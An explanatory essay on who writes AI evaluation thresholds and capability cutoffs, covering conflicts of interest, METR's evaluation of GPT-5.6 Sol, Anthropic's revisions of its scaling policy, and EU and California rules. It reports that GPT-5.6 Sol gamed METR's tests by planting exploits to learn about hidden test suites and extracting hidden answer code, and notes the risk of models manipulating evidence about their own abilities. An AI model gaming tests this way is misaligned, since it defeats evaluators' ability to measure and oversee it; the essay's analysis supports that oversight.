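# Independence and conflict-of-interest rules for authors of AI evaluation thresholds

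## What evaluation thresholds are and how their authors shape the result

An evaluation threshold is a cutoff that an AI company, a legislature or a government body sets in advance to decide when an AI model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, a delayed release or outside review. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes test results as directly affecting whether an organisation deploys a system, rolls it back or gives it more autonomy. The paper also counts the tests, thresholds and grading logic as part of the evidence that the system complies with its rules.

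The term "evaluation threshold" covers both capability thresholds and evaluation criteria. A capability threshold is a stated level of model ability that triggers a duty or a decision. An evaluation criterion is a rule for building, running, scoring or judging a test used to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. A threshold author is anyone who writes or revises either of them. A developer is a company that trains and releases AI models, an evaluator is a person or organisation that tests a model, and an auditor is an outside party that checks whether a developer has met stated requirements, including any the developer set for itself.

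OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, contains a capability threshold called "Critical" for AI self-improvement. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published an evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and development and did not meet the Critical threshold (METR, 2026). No single test score defines the threshold, so someone has to decide what evidence would show whether a model meets it.

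### Four jobs

Setting a threshold in a company policy and deciding whether a particular model has crossed it involves four jobs: writing the threshold, building a relevant test and its scoring rules, running the test, and judging the results alongside any other evidence. "Independently evaluated" can describe one or several of these jobs, so a reader learns little from the phrase.

In the GPT-5.6 Sol case, OpenAI wrote the threshold. METR built and ran the test, using versions of the model that OpenAI supplied. METR also gave a judgement, but it did not trust its own measurement enough to base the judgement on it. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Even if a rule had made METR perfectly independent, OpenAI would still have written the threshold and provided part of the evidence for where the model stood.

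Existing guidance tends to cover only some of these jobs. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes both building evaluations and interpreting their results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how developers report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It explicitly covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests or of the risk judgements. One of its items does connect tests to thresholds, because it covers whether a report states which results, if any, would "rule in" or "rule out" the dangerous capability. Another covers whether the report gives the conditions that would falsify its conclusions, and whether the developer preregistered them, meaning recorded them before seeing the results.

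*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) goes further and gives the jobs to separate institutions. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is an outside assessor that a government designates or licenses. A standards-setting body would define the minimum requirements for an IVO's evaluation, the IVOs would apply them, and oversight bodies would enforce them. The reasoning is that a method may be unable to support the claim even when an evaluator applies it flawlessly. This seems to fit both the views of checklist critics and METR's own experience, and it means that checking the person who runs a test is never enough. But the proposal's list of requirements covers only evaluation criteria, namely evaluation design, approved testing methods, reporting templates and the treatment of uncertainty, and does not include the capability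 threshold.

### One model, three scores

METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol on Time Horizon 1.1, a suite of software tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the suite has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a full day. The result is a "50% time horizon". A horizon of 11 hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person 11 hours, regardless of how long the model itself runs.

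The problem was cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task disallows, to score better without solving the task as set. METR detected it more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated on the same software harness. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

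METR's standard method counts such attempts as failures, but METR also estimated the results of counting them as successes or discarding them. Suppose a law or company policy required stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon of 40 hours or more, a figure invented for this illustration.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Point estimate against a 40-hour threshold |
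|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Not crossed |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Crossed |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given | Crossed |

The model, the tasks and the threshold are the same in every row, so the scoring rule alone determines whether the safeguards apply. With a threshold of 10 hours, the safeguards would apply under all three rules, because every estimate exceeds that threshold. But the highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, so the choice of rule would change the outcome across a wide range of thresholds.

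Counting cheating as failure fits the purpose of the test, since a model that digs out the answer has not shown that it can do the work. Someone worried about danger could reply that breaking out of a test's constraints is itself a worrying ability, and that scoring it as failure hides it. Counting cheating as success gives 270 hours, which would be odd to read literally because it is far beyond both the length of the tasks and the range in which METR trusts its suite. Discarding the attempts seems neutral, but it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, so the interval runs to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement.

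The verdict also depends on which number the rule's author chooses to compare with the threshold. A cautious author might clear a model only if its whole confidence interval lies below 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would then not be cleared even under METR's standard scoring, because the upper end of its interval is 40. An author who wanted strong proof before imposing a duty might require the whole interval to lie above 40 hours, and the duty would then not apply to the model even with the cheating attempts discarded. Earlier choices matter too. METR believes that the prompts in its test software and the exact wording of task instructions can influence how often a model cheats.

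METR had a standard rule before this model appeared, which protects against picking a rule because it gives a welcome result. It also published all three figures, so readers can see how much the result depends on the rule. If it had published only the first, outsiders could not have known that another reasonable rule gave a result more than 20 times as high.

### Ties that could bend a judgement

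Nobody in this example needs to falsify anything to change the outcome. That is why a conflict of interest is usually understood as a financial, professional or personal tie that could bias a person's judgement, whether or not it does.

Pay is the most obvious financial tie between an assessor and a developer. Under a developer-pays model, the assessed company chooses and pays its own assessor, who then has a reason to keep the client happy. A pooled fund is meant to weaken this incentive. Several companies pay into it, and a body that they do not control pays the assessors. McCaslin and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which for decades supported false claims of safety in part by selectively funding sympathetic scientists. Unlike a fee, shares or options in a developer still give the assessor a financial interest after the assignment ends, and they may gain value from the release that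 a threshold would delay.

Both past and prospective employment can bias an evaluator's judgement. A former employee of a developer may keep friends there, its habits of thought and unsold shares. An evaluator who hopes to join a developer has a reason not to annoy it, and this hope goes unrecorded unless someone asks about it. A cooling-off period addresses both cases by requiring a fixed time to pass between working for a developer and assessing it, in either order.

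Dependence on access is less familiar from other industries but matters in AI because the most informative tests often need things that only the developer can provide. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of the model and its raw chain of thought, the step-by-step text the model produces before answering. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR had disclosed the same terms in its evaluation of an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR understood the GPT-5.6 Sol review to be a check for confidential material and says it changed no conclusions because of it. It adds that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The issue is editorial control, the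 power to decide what an evaluation report says and whether it appears. An embedded evaluator, who works inside a developer with access close to that of its staff, gains information but may become more dependent on the developer's goodwill.

A shared outlook is the hardest tie to identify. People who trained together, move between the same few organisations and worry about the same risks may write similar criteria even if they have no financial ties. The STREAM standard has authors from METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the research institute GovAI and Stanford, along with one independent researcher, and was developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and frontier AI companies. That consultation was broad by the field's standards and is not evidence of a shared blind spot, though it cannot rule one out.

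The three basic responses to a conflict of interest are disclosure, recusal and exclusion. Disclosure makes the tie known to readers, contributors or a supervising body but leaves it in place. Recusal withdraws the person from a particular decision or assessment. Exclusion keeps the person or organisation out of the role, either permanently or for a cooling-off period. Each step removes more influence but also more expertise. The loss of expertise matters because many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked with the companies that make them.

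Researchers can disclose a financial tie without removing it. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) declares no known competing interests and reports funding from Deloitte, which sells audit services. The paper states that Deloitte had no role in the study's design, its analysis or the decision to submit it. Readers can take the funding into account when judging the findings, but they have only the researchers' word on how much Deloitte was involved.

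Disclosure of ties is also easy to confuse with disclosure of methods. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's federal industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators share enough for others to interpret a result, assess its quality and limits, use it in deployment decisions and, where feasible, replicate it. The STREAM checklist has similar aims and covers graders, prompts and uncertainty in detail, but none of its summary items covers who paid for the test or where its builders used to work, so a report could meet every item without revealing a conflict of interest.

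### Setting criteria by panel

Having many people set the criteria together also weakens any single author's influence. This is usually done with the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the late 1940s and early 1950s to find out whether experts agree. Typically, organisers ask a panel to rate a list of statements, show the panel the pattern of answers, and ask for new ratings on the statements that remain unsettled.

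Evals-Consensus, an initiative to build agreement on AI evaluation practices, used the Delphi method with input from people in governance, policy, academia, industry and evaluation practice. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reported that the organisers had preregistered the protocol. It also invited readers to propose themselves as participants. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reported that the initiative had launched its first guidance and a public statement signed by individuals and organisations.

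The candidate practices came from a systematic literature review, which *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes as an appendix. The list has 32 headline items, including preregistering an evaluation's design, explaining how scores are combined and interpreted, checking whether a model can game the test, and providing a replication package. Several would have required evaluators to address the cheating question openly before anyone saw a score for GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the headline items mentions conflicts of interest. The closest is a requirement to explain "stakeholders and roles" in a report. This may be partly because the review's codebook, the set of rules for sorting what the reviewers found, puts text about independence under auditing rather than evaluation. According to the codebook's change log, GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote the first draft, and humans then edited it substantially. Because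 a panel mostly rates the items its organisers give it, whoever compiles the list is also a threshold author.

Whoever defines agreement in a consensus study also shapes its result. *Guidance List for repOrting Bibliometric AnaLyses (GLOBAL)* (2026), a Delphi study from another field, accepted an item when 80% of responses fell between 7 and 9 on a nine-point scale, and rejected it when 80% fell between 1 and 3. It notes that 75% is the common cut-off in the literature. On a panel of 100 people who all answer, a practice with 78 supporters passes at 75% and fails at 80%. Pooling responses can also hide disagreement within a group. If 20 of the panel members belong to one group that splits evenly on a practice, and 73 of the other 80 support it, the pooled figure is 83%. The practice passes at either cut-off, even though half of the smaller group opposes it.

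A split between groups does not by itself measure bias. If, hypothetically, industry participants rated replication packages much lower than auditors did, self-interest would explain the gap, because developers would bear the cost and the exposure. But developers may also know more about what such a package would leak or how much work it takes. Auditors have interests too, since a longer list of required practices means more paid work for them. The ratings alone cannot separate these explanations, and they provide no independent standard for judging which group is right.

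Agreement between groups is weaker evidence than it seems, for much the same reasons. Groups can agree because the practice is sound, because they share an outlook, or because the wording is too vague to commit anyone to anything. An open call for participants also tends to attract people who already care about the subject. Participants are grouped by where they work now, so the academic group could include a former developer employee who holds shares, or a professor whose laboratory depends on a company grant. It would be more informative to compare members of the same group who have financial or career ties to a developer with those who do not, which would require the organisers to ask each participant about those ties before the first round.

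## How AI companies write and revise their own thresholds

Staff at frontier AI developers wrote the capability thresholds that the companies apply to their own models, and no panel voted on them. Company executives approve the thresholds and decide when a model has crossed one. The laws passed so far mostly require developers to have and publish thresholds, and let the developers decide what those thresholds are.

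### Who does what

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its procedure in a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. The latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, propose any change to it, including changes to thresholds. The Board approves changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who can appoint Board members. This consultation does not let the Trust veto a change. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may first see a new threshold when it already applies.

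The same two officers, one of them the chief executive, judge where Anthropic stands against its thresholds. Staff experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Colleagues comment on the draft, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders to comment too. The two officers then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will develop or release. The Board and the Trust are told of the decision afterwards. They must approve it only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose much of the same risk anyway.

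*Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) already gave the two officers the final word on whether a model was safely below a threshold. The same announcement named Jared Kaplan to succeed Sam McCandlish, a fellow co-founder, as Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer also interprets the policy, which matters because the thresholds are written in ordinary prose that can be read in many ways.

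Anthropic has fairly strict conflict-of-interest rules for the outsiders who review its Risk Reports. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and everyone above them in the organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them also may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Anthropic also wants reviewers whose income and reputation do not depend entirely on it and similar companies. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. The policy has no matching rule for the people who write the thresholds, and it is hard to see how it could, since a chief executive could meet such a rule only by owning no part of the company.

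Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if it concludes that a model crosses its threshold for automated AI research and one of the officers, the Board or the Trust judges that the public report omits information a safety researcher would need. The company's own judgment about the threshold therefore helps determine whether anyone outside must check its reasoning. The Trust can request a review at other times, and at least 200 employees see the unredacted report and can object if the public version hides too much. Reviewers comment on the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions. Their list of topics does not include whether the threshold is in the right place, though Anthropic lets them publish anything that is not confidential.

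OpenAI divides the work in much the same way. In the version of its Preparedness Framework published in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on whether a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" threshold and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a Board committee oversees the decision. Proposed changes to the framework go through the same process. Under the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind sets its own thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, runs "early warning" tests to see when a model is getting close to one, and has its own governance bodies decide how to respond. Both companies take outside advice, but neither framework gives an outsider the power to set or veto a threshold.

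### Five wordings of one threshold

Anthropic has worded its threshold for automated AI research five different ways since it first adopted one, as its changelog and its page of policy updates together show.

| Version | Date | What Anthropic did to the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Added a threshold for systems that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Split it into two levels: fully automating entry-level research work, and dramatically accelerating the rate of effective scaling |
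| 3.0 | February 2026 | Described the acceleration as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Specified that the doubling applies to progress in AI capabilities overall, and not to researchers' productivity |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Excluded the case where AI speeds up research but overall progress stays constant or slows |

The threshold is now met if a set of models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, the doubling plausibly owes a lot to automation rather than to more staff or computing power, and it seems likely to lead to even faster acceleration. Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest progress it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models.

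Doubling the rate of progress here means making two years' worth of progress in one year. Because progress compounds, this squares the yearly factor. In Anthropic's example, computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient in a baseline year, for a combined factor of 9. Doubling the rate would give a factor of about 81, rather than 18.

The entry-level threshold in version 2.1 has no counterpart in the current table. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross that threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like." Anthropic released version 3.0 two weeks later. A suspicious reader could conclude that it moved the threshold as its models reached it. However, Anthropic had already committed to writing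 sabotage risk reports for every frontier model clearly beyond Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. The new policy also contains a separate threshold for misaligned systems with access to sensitive assets, which applies as soon as serious sabotage becomes plausible. Anthropic concedes in the policy that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

The July change is easier to assess because it clearly answers a specific question. Suppose that research progress would have slowed to half its old pace for reasons unrelated to AI, but AI tools doubled it back to the old pace. AI would then be making research twice as fast as it would otherwise be, but the measured rate would not have changed, so the threshold would not be met under version 3.4. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and a trend held level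 by opposing forces may stay level. I find no flaw in that reasoning, but the change makes the threshold trigger later, and Anthropic made it to a threshold that binds Anthropic itself.

The exact position of the threshold mattered within days of that revision. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covered its models as of 15 July and put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which had access to the private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures. In Anthropic's example, a full doubling would turn a factor of 9 into 81, and 1.97 would turn it into about 76. "Less than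 a factor of 2" was therefore accurate but gave readers little idea of how close to 2 the figure was. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November 2026, in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing. According to Zinner, the company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The policy allows this, since Anthropic can "observe or expect" a doubling. The wording is sensible because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waited for them would act late. But outsiders can check a forecast only if the company shares it, and Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing forecasts for future models.

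The declaration also revealed a gap in the policy. In a system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) dated a day earlier, Anthropic had judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because one concerns a model and the other concerns the company's pace of research. But the policy requires outside review of reports covering a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. It is unclear whether this requirement applies when the company as a whole has crossed the threshold but no particular model has. The Responsible Scaling Officer settles such questions.

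### The dropped pledge to pause

A company that writes its own threshold can keep the threshold unchanged but change what happens when a model crosses it, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the original commitment as a promise to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

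Version 3.0 replaced that promise with a list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it does not promise to do alone. The current policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two cases. If it has or is about to have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If there is strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether either case applies.

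Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defends the change and points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, which had long included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if others did not adopt similar ones.

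In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic was right to be open about the change but argues that it broke promises people had relied on. In a second post on the policy, he concludes that the whole arrangement rests on trust because the company can change the contents at any time. He and Karnofsky agree that Anthropic kept the power to revise the policy, but disagree about whether outsiders were entitled to treat the text as binding. For anyone deciding how much weight to give a company threshold, the power to revise matters more than this disagreement, because disclosing that power does not make the threshold any firmer.

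Anthropic had also loosened some of its evaluation criteria earlier, with less notice. In a review of its first year under the policy, it disclosed that one round of tests had finished three days late, that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that tests in one domain had not been designed to show the required safety margin. The October 2024 version then extended the testing interval from three months to six and removed the fixed margin. It also replaced tests specified in advance with a general argument that a model is far enough from the threshold, partly because asking the Board to approve each test beforehand had become impractical. Anthropic considered the shortfalls minor and had technical reasons for each change, but it was able to double a testing interval that it had itself missed.

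### Judging its own progress

The AI research threshold depends on evidence that mostly exists inside the company, some of which comes from asking staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR drew on interviews and informal Slack polls. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR estimated that, over roughly the same period, benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

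The gap between 12 and 1.9 could arise without any exaggeration by employees, because someone can write code 12 times as fast and still wait for the same experiment to finish. Anthropic's policy distinguishes productivity from progress for this reason. But the gap makes staff estimates a poor basis for deciding whether progress has doubled. Respondents may also have reasons to lean either way, since a high estimate makes the product look good and a low one keeps the company further from its threshold. The confidence interval extends well above and below 2, so the conclusion depends, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol, on how much certainty the threshold requires.

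In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. She reached her conclusion four days before Anthropic's declaration, which suggests that a well-informed outsider can apply the company's definition at least as quickly as the company does.

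Outsiders can check much less than METR can. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. The second reason is a real safety concern, but both reasons support the same redactions, so readers cannot tell how much each one influenced the decision.

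Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads, and uses its own models to make the ratings. This creates another difficulty, because the models help measure their own abilities. Under the policy, once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, analysts should consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

Anthropic grades its safety goals in the same way. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding them. Anthropic set the goal, chose to assess it through its own report, and marked it complete on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The comparison with outside participants is useful because Anthropic could fail it, but the company still decided what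 counted as a more substantial set of findings.

### Verdicts against the company's interest

Developers sometimes announce that they have crossed a serious threshold even when doing so is against their interests. In September 2026, OpenAI declared that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under the April 2025 framework, a model at that level needs safeguards during development as well as before release, so the finding brought costs and delay. OpenAI could have argued for a lower level, since it had written the definition and was judging the evidence.

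Anthropic's November declaration is a more mixed case. It invited scrutiny just as the company was selling shares to the public, but a company that sells shares has legal reasons to disclose risks, and some investors may take rapid self-improvement as good news. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, drawing on TechCrunch's coverage, reported that the company had said earlier that month that it was considering updating the policy to preserve human control over development. A company may well need to revise its rules when it reaches a situation they were meant for, but that is also when it has the most to gain from revising them.

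The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. The company also adopted a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. In the same announcement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended 60 to 90 days. He said that the company might lengthen its waiting period and that even a short delay prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor. Still, Anthropic's waiting period is less than a quarter of the minimum Amodei recommends. This is roughly what one would expect from the collective action argument when a developer writes its own rules under competition.

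These cases show that companies can rule against themselves, but outsiders can't tell how often this happens because they don't see the close calls that companies decided in their own favor.

### How the law treats company thresholds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities. Under the law, a catastrophic risk is roughly a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law does not set the thresholds, so each developer decides how capable a model must be before such harm is likely enough to act on.

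Under SB 53, a developer that ignores its published framework, or makes materially false statements about it, can face a civil penalty. The developer can still change the thresholds in that framework, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. The state can therefore punish a company for breaking its own rule, but has little power over a company that openly weakens it. Anthropic declines to adopt any statutory definition of catastrophic risk in its voluntary policy and handles SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, so California cannot necessarily enforce a promise made in the policy.

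New York's RAISE Act also relies on frameworks that developers write for themselves. GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Karnofsky writes that he had hoped governments with enough political will would treat voluntary company practice as a floor for regulation. A company that writes an early threshold can therefore influence what the law later expects of its competitors. Illinois goes further by requiring annual outside audits from 2028, but developers still write the frameworks they are audited against.

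In the European Union, developers that sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI define their own "systemic risk tiers". The Code, which independent experts drafted, names the risks that every signatory must assess, including cyber attacks and loss of control. For each risk, the signatory writes measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, and justifies them to the EU's AI Office. Companies have less freedom than under SB 53, because they cannot omit a named risk or write tiers too vague to measure. They can still choose how high to set the tiers, so two signatories with similar models may set them differently.

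Developers also publish joint guidance on thresholds and safety testing through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Joint drafting can stop one company from adopting an unusually convenient definition, but all the members share an interest in definitions they can accept. Anthropic has also proposed a threshold for government action, suggesting to Congress that the government act only on an imminent risk of 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage, figures that resemble California's. The imminence requirement matters because much of the case for capability thresholds is that they trigger action before a danger is close.

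### What experts think of company authorship

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues from GovAI, the OECD and Oxford asked experts who should set thresholds. They invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts, and received responses from 166 between mid-September and mid-October 2024. Participants rated 98 statements, grouped under 13 questions, on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement).

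| Statement | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| External actors should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds for now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The last statement in the table had the lowest score in the survey, and the statement on conflicts of interest had the second highest. Participants generally preferred that several groups set thresholds together. The third row shows that they were not simply calling for the state to take over.

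The conflict-of-interest rating does not measure how often or how badly conflicts influence the process, because the statement was only that they *can*, which almost anyone would accept. The answers on authorship are more informative because participants had to reject a real arrangement. About 22% of those who gave their sector worked in the private sector, but company authorship is not among the five statements on which Schuett and colleagues report the largest differences between private-sector participants and the rest. One of those five concerned notifying an independent public body after a model exceeds a capability threshold. Private-sector participants rated it 0.5 on average, compared with 1.33 for everyone else.

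The survey's sample and design limit what can be concluded from these numbers. More than half of the people invited did not take part, and only about 126 rated the statements on who should set thresholds. The researchers asked participants for their sector, gender and country, but not whether they held shares in a developer or had worked for one. The "private sector" category also covers far more than AI developers. The survey did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and the researchers acknowledge that making thresholds the subject without asking this may have made thresholds seem desirable.

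### Knowledge, speed and interest

The best argument for company authorship is that developers know things nobody else does. METR needed an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic to estimate an acceleration that is much harder to see in public models alone, as Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A legislature that set a threshold in 2023 would have had less information and might have picked the wrong thing to measure. In its first policy, Anthropic set levels of a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently that would trigger stronger safeguards, but it later decided that those levels did not justify the safeguards.

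A related advantage is that companies can revise their own thresholds quickly. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, including four revisions after the February 2026 rewrite. Some revisions fixed ambiguities, such as the confusion between faster research and more productive researchers. Few laws change that quickly. An outdated threshold can miss a dangerous model or occupy scarce safety staff with a harmless one.

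Developers' knowledge is a reason to listen to them, but it does not follow that they should have the final say. A drug company knows more about its drug than the regulator does and supplies the evidence, but it does not choose the standard for approval. Speed is also less reassuring when the party making a revision benefits from it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes companies that set their own rules and "grade their own homework", and argues that lawmakers should specify which systems need independent checking.

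A company could limit the conflict of interest and keep most of the speed by proposing a new threshold and waiting for an outside body to approve it, or by tightening a threshold at once but loosening it only after a notice period. Neither approach would require a regulator to understand the models as well as their developers do. Anthropic writes in its own policy that the best long-term arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are good enough.

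## How the European Union screens the experts who write and apply its criteria

The European Union has moved slightly towards the arrangement that Anthropic describes. Thirteen outside experts drafted the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A panel of 60 experts now advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on these models. The Commission screened both groups for ties to developers, using quite different tests.

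The Code's drafters wrote evaluation criteria that set out which risks a developer must assess, how it must test for them, and when an outside evaluator must take part. They wrote no capability thresholds, because each developer defines its own risk tiers under the Code.

### Choosing the drafters

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest to Participate*, which closed on 25 August 2024, invited academics and other independent experts to volunteer as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered assessing systemic risks, reducing them, and managing them inside a company. The AI Office chose the chairs for their expertise, independence, and ability to run a large drafting process. The chairs wrote successive drafts of the Code based on comments from some 1,000 participants, but the AI Office and a board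 of member states still had to judge the finished Code adequate.

The call required chairs to have "no financial interest or other interest, which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". This could rule out any financial interest in a developer, or only those large and direct enough to matter. The call set no minimum sum, no look-back period and no rule about relatives, so the AI Office had to decide for itself which interests counted.

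Candidates also had to declare any direct or indirect interest related to the drafting. The AI Office told them only that it "might" publish the declarations and CVs of those it appointed. If it does not publish them, outsiders know that a chair passed the test but not what the AI Office considered.

The chairs worked between September 2024 and April 2025, with weekly commitments and some intensive stretches. They were unpaid, so they did not depend on a fee from anyone with a stake in the text. But few people can give that much time unless an employer keeps paying them, so the employer's funding also matters, and the call did not specifically mention it.

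### Separate workshops for developers

The AI Office regarded developers as the Code's "main addressees" and invited them to dedicated workshops with the chairs in every drafting round, in addition to the plenary meetings open to all participants. This makes sense because developers know which tests they can actually run. To balance this access, the AI Office promised to make the discussions transparent, for example by sharing the minutes with everyone in the plenary.

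*Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and its partner LobbyControl, describes a less balanced process. Fifteen of the organisations reportedly invited to the developers' workshops, nearly half of the total, were American companies. About 350 other organisations could not attend, and sources told the two groups that the promised minutes never arrived. For the larger meetings, these organisations submitted questions in advance on an online platform, where others could vote for the questions, and the AI Office normally considered the ten with the most votes. Civil society groups had one workshop of their own, after the third draft, where they were told that only minor changes were still possible.

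The Commission rejected the criticism. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone involved could contribute equally and "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second claim is true of written comments, which any participant could send within two weeks of a working group meeting, but it seems inconsistent with the AI Office's call, which reserved a channel for developers. Google, by contrast, had complained to the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed developers, which was true by headcount.

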